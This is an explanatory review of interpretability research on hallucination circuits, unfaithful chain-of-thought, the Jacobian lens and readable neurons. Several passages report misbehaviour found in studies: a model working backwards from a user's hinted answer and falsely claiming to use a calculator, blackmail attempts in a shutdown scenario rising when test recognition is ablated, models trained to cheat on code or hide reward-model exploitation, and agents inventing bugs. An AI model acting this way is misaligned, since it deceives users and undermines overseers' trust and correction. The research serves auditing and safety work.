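When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a member of the team. None of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active for Batson, and activating them made the model invent an answer. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the team inhibited them strongly enough.

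Haiku probably recognized Karpathy's name, and this suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess. In the table, the total for Karpathy is the same whether the user asks about his field or his publications. The label "known answer" is therefore too strong, since the features can be active when the model recognizes only the name.

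In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied similar errors on a larger scale, without tracing this circuit. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might answer "Chicago", which it associates strongly with Obama, instead of "Honolulu". For every wrong answer, the team blocked attention to the name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed the error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers.

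Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others. Methods that detect errors from a model's internal states or confidence worked well on the other errors (AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93) but much less well on the associated ones (0.48 to 0.69). A model trained to refuse learned to do so in 82% of the other cases but only 33% of the associated ones.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the team counted only errors that depended strongly on the name. However, corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also affected both groups in much the same way. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about popular subjects and 1% of answers about obscure ones. This fits the explanation of the Karpathy error, though it does not show that these models use Haiku's circuit.

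### Known and unknown names in other models

Before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored every SAE feature:

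separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They reversed this score to find features for unknown names. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose those at the top. In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for known names was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the best one for unknown names was active on the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

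Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while adding the known-name feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger models, and the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The SAEs came from the base version of Gemma, so fine-tuning probably connected refusal to a signal that already existed in the base model.

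The unknown-name feature also affects the attention heads that copy facts about a name to the last token. When Ferrando and colleagues added the feature, these heads attended less to the name, even when the model knew the name. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model both more likely to refuse and less able to retrieve facts.

The team also looked for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. In the older Gemma 2B, one feature was active on texts about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Among questions the model answered, this feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The model therefore contains some information about whether it can answer a particular question, but it still gave the wrong answers.

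*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the steering experiments. In the same chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented cases and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not change how often the model refused.

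The results may differ because the features are in different layers. Galeone and colleagues used a feature in layer 22, after two of the main fact-copying heads, which are in layers 18 and 20. Ferrando and colleagues found their best features in the middle layers, early enough to influence these heads. Galeone and colleagues' newer result still shows that a feature can reliably identify invented names without controlling refusal.

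A model can recognize that a name is unfamiliar and still answer questions about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. Yet the models' 2,520 answers about athletes included only two refusals, although two-thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented. A model can also recognize a name without having reliable facts about the person. Even the smallest model's activations distinguished the 42 famous athletes, but by a strict measure it answered correctly about none of them, and the largest model did so for only 19.

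How often a model invents an answer also depends on the type of question. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 15 types of question about invented subjects. For each type, they also measured how well a single linear map could turn a model's representation of a real subject, such as a landmark, into its representation of the answer, such as the landmark's country. Models answered instead of refusing more often on the types where the map worked better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

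One possible reason is that a general rule can produce a plausible answer for any subject, such as "Scorpius" for the constellation of an invented star. In terms of Haiku's two competing paths, such a rule would strengthen the path towards an answer even when the model does not recognize the name. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

Current models still differ widely in how they respond to unfamiliar names. According to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognize about 5% of invented names, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 20%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) similarly reports that some models often decline to describe little-known people, while others always write a confident biography. Differences in fine-tuning could explain this, but behaviour alone cannot show whether a model failed to detect that a name was unfamiliar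 or detected it and answered anyway.

### Three pieces of written arithmetic

Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 came after the answer. If a model writes out its reasoning first, this chain of thought becomes part of the input from which it produces the answer, so it might seem a more reliable record. Lindsey and colleagues examined three cases, with different results:

| Problem | Written reasoning | Main evidence in the graph | Interpretation |
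|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | Takes the square root of 64 | A path that computes the square root of 64 | The text matches the computation |
| cos(23423) | Claims to use a calculator | No path that computes a cosine | The model probably guesses |
| cos(23423), with the user's answer | Gives the cosine as 0.8 | A path from the user's answer to 0.8 | The model works backwards |

In the third case, the model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have calculated a result of 4 by hand. The graph for the cosine contains features for the user's 4 and for the 5, which comes both from the problem and from Haiku's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". The features for 4 and 5 lead to features for dividing by 5, then to a "4 / 5 → 0.8" feature group and a "say 8" group. The model derived the cosine from the user's suggested answer, although it was supposed to calculate the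 answer from the cosine.

The team tested this path by inhibiting each group of features in turn, which weakened the later features in every case. Inhibiting "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made an 8 less likely, and inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 also moved the model away from 0.8.

The team then changed the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the written reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, Haiku always calculated the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. A reader could not have told from the original response alone whether Haiku had estimated the cosine or worked backwards, because the true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, which rounds to 0.8.

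Lindsey and colleagues call the second case "bullshitting", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speaking without regard for the truth, and the third motivated reasoning. The graphs do not establish that the model has any such attitude. They also do not show what the attention heads attended to, so they cannot explain why the model used the hint at all.

### What a missing path can prove

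The interpretation of the second case relies on the team not finding a path for the calculation in the graph, which is weak evidence that the model performed no calculation. Part of the calculation could be in the error nodes, pruning might have removed it, or it might depend on how the attention patterns formed. A more general problem is that graphs omit inactive features.

Lindsey and colleagues raise this objection themselves, suggesting that the model could at least favour certain digits because cosines of random angles are often close to 1 or −1. About 29% of such cosines are above 0.9 or below −0.9, compared with 10% if all values were equally likely. A guess based on this pattern would use some mathematical knowledge without calculating the cosine of 23423.

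Haiku had no access to a calculator, so its claim to have used one is false whatever the graph contains. Testing it on many large angles could help show whether it calculated the cosine in some other way. If its answers followed the true cosines more closely than guesses based on their usual distribution, Haiku would have to be doing some calculation that the graph missed. Otherwise, any hidden calculation would have little effect on its answers.

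The third case is stronger because the graph contains a path from the hint, and the experiments confirmed the hint's influence. The model's answer changed with the hint while the problem stayed the same, so even if the model also computed the true cosine somewhere the graph does not show, that computation could not have determined the answer.

In all three cases, the team already had a clear idea of what it might find and could change the prompt to check. Someone auditing a model's reasoning on an unfamiliar problem may have neither advantage.

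### Detecting mismatches automatically

In May 2026, Shen, Tan and colleagues proposed a way to detect unfaithful reasoning without a researcher reading each graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called CIE-Scorer, which compares attribution graphs with the text that the model wrote:

1. Divide the reasoning into sentences and find the important tokens in each. These are tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change the rest of the sentence or what follows.
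2. Build a small attribution graph for each sentence from these tokens, and use a neural network to turn it into a vector. This vector represents the computation.
3. Average the model's activations in layer 15 over the tokens of each sentence to get a second vector, which represents the written text.
4. Link the vectors of each kind into a graph of the whole argument, with edges between consecutive sentences and between similar ones.
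5. Measure the distance between the two graphs, and classify the reasoning as unfaithful if it exceeds a threshold.

The distance s takes into account differences between the sentence vectors and between the links that connect them. Training uses examples that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful:

loss for faithful reasoning = s

loss for unfaithful reasoning = max(0, m − s)

Here m is a minimum distance the researchers choose. If m is 1, an unfaithful example at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the loss, and one at a distance of 1.2 adds nothing. Training therefore adjusts the detector until the distances agree with the labels, so a large distance does not by itself directly measure a mismatch.

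The team tested the detector on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, using labelled examples from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark with four types of question. They compared it with 11 other methods. These included random guessing, five tests that alter the reasoning or the answer options, a language model that judges the text by detailed criteria, and an earlier circuit-based classifier called CRV. The accuracies, in percent, were:

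| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language-model judge | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 61.1 | 68.0 |
| Algebra | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| Biomedicine | 78.0 | 70.2 | 64.3 |

CIE-Scorer led the strongest competitor by 3.3 to 11.5 percentage points. (The paper's text gives a lead of 5.4 points for algebra, but its results show 3.3.) Measured by F1, the lead was only 1.4 to 4.2 points. CIE-Scorer also traced 62–69% fewer tokens than CRV, which ran out of memory on the logic and biomedical questions.

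The labels are the main reason for caution. Annotators judged whether reasoning was faithful from signs they could observe, such as steps that seemed to justify an answer already chosen, without an independent record of what the model computed. The 78% accuracy therefore measures agreement with their judgements. If they labelled convincing but unfaithful reasoning as faithful, the detector would be marked wrong for classifying it correctly.

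It is also unclear how much the circuits contribute. Both vectors come from the model's internals, but the 11 methods Shen and colleagues compared against did not include a simple probe on the activations. Linear probes had outperformed SAE features at detecting harmful requests, so that comparison would be important. Removing the network that encodes the circuit graphs lowered accuracy by about 15% on average, but this does not show how well a separately trained probe would do.

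The detector worked less well on subjects that differed from its training data, though training on biomedical questions worked as well for logic questions as training on logic did. For most transfers to or from algebra, its F1 score was less than half that of a detector trained on the target subject. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses the structure of attribution graphs for a related task, predicting whether a model's answer is faithful to the documents it retrieved.

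The method also inherits the problem of missing paths and makes it worse by tracing only selected tokens within each sentence. In Haiku's cosine problem, the most revealing path began with the 4 in the user's message. A graph of only the tokens in Haiku's own sentence could still contain features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", but it would not show that the 4 came from the user.

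## The Jacobian lens and concepts a model has not put into words

A model's written reasoning can differ from its computation, so reading intermediate concepts directly from the activations would be useful. Attribution graphs can reveal these concepts, but only after researchers have trained a dictionary and worked out what its features mean. Methods called lenses skip both steps and translate an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary.

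### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest of these methods is the logit lens, which reads the residual stream at an earlier layer as if it were the final vector. This works fairly well in late layers, where the remaining layers change the vector little. In early layers, a model may store a concept in a direction that later layers convert into the direction for the word. The logit lens skips this conversion, so its output for early layers is often nonsense.

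Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question whose intermediate answer is "Mars" and final answer is "red". The logit lens found both words in later layers, but before layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". (They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of model depth.) The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction. It returned "red" from layer 38 onward and so skipped the intermediate answer.

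In July 2026, the team proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. It records how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. Let h(t) be the residual stream at some layer and token position t, and z(t′) the final vector at the same position or a later one. For a small change in h(t):

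change in z(t′) ≈ ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) × change in h(t)

The team calculated these Jacobians on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to the model's training data, and averaged them:

J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) over all prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix J per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and continue as the model does after its last layer:

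token scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W contains the output vectors of all tokens, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. If J left every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the score measures how strongly the activation tends to make the model say a word, now or later. A word can therefore score highly even if the model is not about to say it.

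### Why the average matters

In this invented example, the residual stream has two entries. In the final vector, the first entry is the logit of "spider" and the second is the logit of "eight". Halfway through the model, the activation is (0, 2), and the second entry represents a spider. What later layers do with it depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | Effect on "spider" of adding 1 to the second entry | Effect on "eight" |
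|---|---|---|
| Asks how many legs the animal has | 0 | 3 |
| Each of three other prompts | 2 | 0 |
| Average of all four | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Without the rescaling, the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3 and "eight" a score of 1.5. The logit lens gives "spider" 0 and "eight" 2, because it treats the entries as if they already had the meaning they will have at the end. The Jacobian for the first prompt alone also favours "eight", by 6 to 0. This result correctly predicts the activation's effect on this prompt, but it doesn't show the concept that led to the answer. Averaging shows what the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts.

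Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt where they knew the intermediate concept in advance. The J-lens ranked that concept higher than the other two lenses did on all six, and averaging over as few as ten prompts was enough for it to beat them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the team considers an advantage because a lens that predicts the output too well hides the steps before it.

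### The J-space

Each token has a J-lens vector at every layer, which is the direction that raises the token's score. A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has entries. Any activation is therefore a sum of J-lens vectors in many different ways, and being such a sum says nothing special about it. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as all vectors of the form:

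a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

Here the v's are J-lens vectors and k is small, usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest vector of this form, and the remainder lies outside the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active above chance, but they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

The number of separate ideas is smaller, because the J-lens also lists related words. After "shark" alone, it also listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer.

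The J-lens's results also depend on depth. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, they are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they are often words for abstract concepts, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. When the team asked the model to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted to five. In the middle layers, however, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which track the model's progress, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The team then used interventions to test whether the model relies on such concepts.

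### Swapping one concept for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to identify a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. The team then exchanged the "spider" and "ant" vectors:

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

V holds the two J-lens vectors, c is the amount of each in the activation, and c′ is the same two amounts exchanged. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant", the swapped activation contains 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider". The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

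On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The standard swap moves only as much of a concept as the activation already contained, so the concern about strong interventions in the Dallas experiment applies less here.

The "spider" vector might contain some of the answer "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. To check, the team compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

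Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has a special role, since other directions might encode the same concept and work just as well. Without using the lens, they built a representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split this representation into its J-space component, which held 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from changing the concept's J-space component in other layers, swapping the remainder succeeded in 6% of cases. This is strong evidence that the small J-space component carries most of the causal effect in these tasks.

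The model can also use the same vector to answer different kinds of question. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, perhaps because the model represents it in a form that the lens captures poorly.

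The team also tested a rhyming couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens listed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "coming fight". When the team swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed too, so in this case the model both planned the rhyme in advance and chose the earlier word to fit it.

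### Holding or suppressing a concept on instruction

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens listed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The model copied the sentence both times.

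Over many such trials, the concept hardly ever appeared without an instruction. It appeared fairly often when the model was told to think about it, and more often in larger models. An instruction to ignore the concept made it appear less often, but still more often than no instruction did, so the model's control is limited. Some of the apparent control may just be a response to the word, because mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as reliably as asking the model to focus on it.

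In a further test with 40 concepts, the model almost always failed when told not to think about a concept. Under this instruction, the lens also listed "damn" in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. In the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. The team tentatively interprets these words as a trace of the model monitoring itself. However, the experiment did not show that the failure to suppress the concept caused them, so they might instead be a response to the prohibition.

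### What survives without the J-space

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the model was already likely to say next, so that the ablation would remove intermediate concepts and not the answer. The strongest form of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near-perfect to almost zero.

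Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. On summaries, translation, open trivia questions and sonnets, it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

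Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs the J-space, and automatic processing, which does not. It is not always easy to predict which tasks need the J-space. Translation might seem automatic for a language model, and trivia questions need factual recall just as many multiple-choice questions do. The team suggests that independence from the J-space could define "automatic", but that would make the division a matter of definition rather than a finding.

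Experiments that hold the information constant and vary only the task avoid this problem. The model read one of eight passages, such as one in Spanish, and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The J-lens listed "Spanish" during all these tasks, even the continuation.

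The line-breaking task gave a similar result. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing text of a fixed width, the J-lens listed almost no numbers, although the model broke its lines in about the right place. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The J-lens would probably miss mechanisms such as the curve on which Haiku 3.5 tracks its position in a line.

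### Signs of recognising a test

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. Gurnee and colleagues examined a well-known scenario in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it had written anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail", and later "threat" and "survival". It also listed "fake" and "fictional".

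The team removed the J-lens vectors for about 30 such words, including "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model's written reasoning described the situation as a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses (7%), up from 0 of 180.

Recognising the test therefore seems to have contributed to the good behaviour, though the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds. Removing so many vectors at every token could also have disturbed other parts of the decision. The result is better evidence that such tests can mislead than of how the model would behave outside a test.

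### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues next applied the J-lens to two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its developers had fine-tuned it on documents about ways of cheating, then used reinforcement learning on those tasks, and finally added safety training that only partly corrected its behaviour. The team gave the model 40 ordinary programming requests and forced each response to begin with "I". At that token, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent in the lens output. These words were almost absent in a comparison model without this training.

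These words were already common after the fine-tuning on documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. They became more common with reinforcement learning and less common after the safety training. The lens clearly detected an effect of the training, but the words may partly reflect text about cheating that the model was trained on, and they do not prove that it intended to cheat on a particular request.

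The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. One such bias favoured recipes with chocolate. The J-lens listed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". It listed neither word for a comparison model, and the logit lens did not find them in the misbehaving one.

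In both cases, the team knew what the model had learned and which words would reveal it. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat". But unlike a probe, the J-lens doesn't require anyone to choose the words in advance, and it could help select transcripts for closer inspection. Researchers have since used several internal methods to investigate real incidents.

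### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with concepts that it is ready to put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Start Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 tasks and stop each one at a random turn.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
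3. Have the model write an answer based on 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles and train the model to give this answer, without training it on any of its actions in the task.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model saw 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and inserted a false one, and had to summarize the agent's progress. In another, 100 role-play scenarios included hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model scored the responses from 0 for openly honest to 1 for clearly deceptive:

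| Test | Original model | After training | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The last two columns give the scores after the team removed the J-lens vectors of words such as "ethical", "truth" and "constitution", chosen from those that had become more active during training. In the first test, removing them eliminated most of the improvement without affecting the original model. In the second, it made both models more deceptive and eliminated only part of the trained model's advantage.

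The experiment is strong evidence that training a model on what it would say can change what it does. The evidence that this happens through the J-space is good for the first test and weaker for the second. Both tests concern honesty, so it is unclear whether the method works as well for other behaviour.

### What the lens can miss

The J-lens can identify only concepts that a single token expresses. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for phrases but expect these can be improved. The lens also returns an unstructured list, so finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together does not show how the model has related them.

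Averaging can also hide effects. Suppose adding 1 to an entry raises a word's logit by 2 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average slope is zero, so the lens would miss the effect even though the entry affects the logit on every prompt. The slopes also describe only the effects of small changes, so the lens may miss a feature that does nothing until it crosses a threshold.

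The lens's output is noisy in the early layers, perhaps because the model has not yet formed concepts that it could put into words, or because it stores them in a way that the averaged matrix cannot read. Even in the middle layers, some of the words the lens returns make no apparent sense. The absence of a suspicious word is therefore weak evidence that a model has no harmful plan. Gurnee and colleagues add that misbehaviour a model has practised often enough might become automatic and bypass the J-space.

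The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public, but the team released its code, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model as part of an invited commentary.

### The claim of a global workspace

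Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes. A person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

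Besides the experiments on report, control and reasoning, the team looked for signs of broadcasting in the model's weights. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads also seemed to specialize in copying J-space content between tokens. When the team removed the top 1% of such heads, the model's success rate at reporting a concept injected into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Removing them changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the team removed random heads.

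Anthropic invited several researchers to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, who had helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark and accept that the J-space makes information globally available. But they argue that the team had not fully demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace that researchers observe in brains.

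Partly in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, the team ran further experiments, including one that mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions, but from about layer 38 they mostly settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcome this result but still consider it unclear whether the model's workspace has limits like those of the human workspace. They also point out that the brain sustains information through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers and can continue a line of thought only by producing more tokens.

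In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, because separate mechanisms might make different concepts available. The lens selects vectors for their influence on later tokens, so the vectors' broad effects are only limited evidence of a shared mechanism. A workspace in the full sense of global workspace theory would also have to connect specialized modules, and the experiments did not identify such modules.

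These claims all concern what the model does with information, which philosophers call access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness, meaning whether there is anything it feels like to be the model. Anthropic also writes that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences.

When researchers suppressed part of the J-space while Claude described its stream of consciousness, the descriptions remained fluent but became more mechanical and used fewer words for feelings. Suppression had the same effect when Claude described the experience of an imagined person waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, and the result does not show that Claude has experiences itself.

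The functional findings are stronger evidence of experience under some theories of consciousness than under others. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it enter the workspace, and they expect the supposed further problem of experience to disappear as science explains how this works. They still urge caution in comparing Claude with people, because it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin and colleagues think the results should make us modestly more confident that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. The workspace theory was developed to explain which human mental states are conscious, so it may leave out conditions that all humans meet and a language model does not, such as having a living body.

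## The dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Attribution graphs replace a model's neurons with learned features because researchers had found most neurons impossible to describe. The replacement takes a lot of computation to train and never reproduces the original exactly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that replacing the neurons may be unnecessary because most of them are readable. The essay drew attention partly because Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could explain under 2% of a language model's neurons.

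Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Goodfire benefits if customers believe models can be understood, and it also produced the main follow-up study, so independent tests are especially valuable.

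### Cats, cars and pool tables

The cat-and-car neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to foxes' faces but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

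These other images are better evidence than the cats and cars. Almost any two objects have something in common, so finding a shared property afterwards proves little. But the "V shape" hypothesis predicts how the neuron should respond to pool tables and snails, and those predictions seem correct.

On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active therefore still cannot tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car. A later neuron also needs input from other neurons to distinguish the two.

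### Recursive generalization

Some neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network lacks the space to give each concept its own neuron, so it packs together unrelated concepts that rarely occur at the same time. Cammarata instead proposes that a neuron starts with one concept and comes to respond to related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization. He describes a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so a researcher who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

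He traces the idea to 2021 research on CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a CLIP neuron that responded to the character Spider-Man, to a picture of a spider and to a picture of the word "spider".

If superposition is right, neurons in a smaller network should combine more unrelated concepts, whereas under recursive generalization each should cover a broader concept, such as cars in general instead of one type of car. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, and reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts but stayed readable. He attributes the original network's unreadable last layer to its architecture. When he used later improvements to the design without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99–100%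 of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

He also rejects the example of superposition in *Zoom In*, where a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to detect a car from that combination of dog neurons. He says none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

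This seriously weakens the evidence from InceptionV1, but there is also evidence of superposition in other networks. The tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* stored more features than they had dimensions, and earlier research on language models reported clear examples of superposition alongside neurons with a single meaning.

Researchers also risk seeing connections that aren't there, because an imaginative person can relate almost anything to anything. Some of Cammarata's examples avoid this. One neuron in a large language model responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. Anyone can decode the addresses and see that they contain "pr" words. The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is harder to check without a record of how the neuron changed during training.

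### Ninety percent of poles

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The classic neuron replaces negative totals with zero, so it has only a positive pole. Neurons in the Qwen models compute two weighted sums of the input x and multiply them:

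activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

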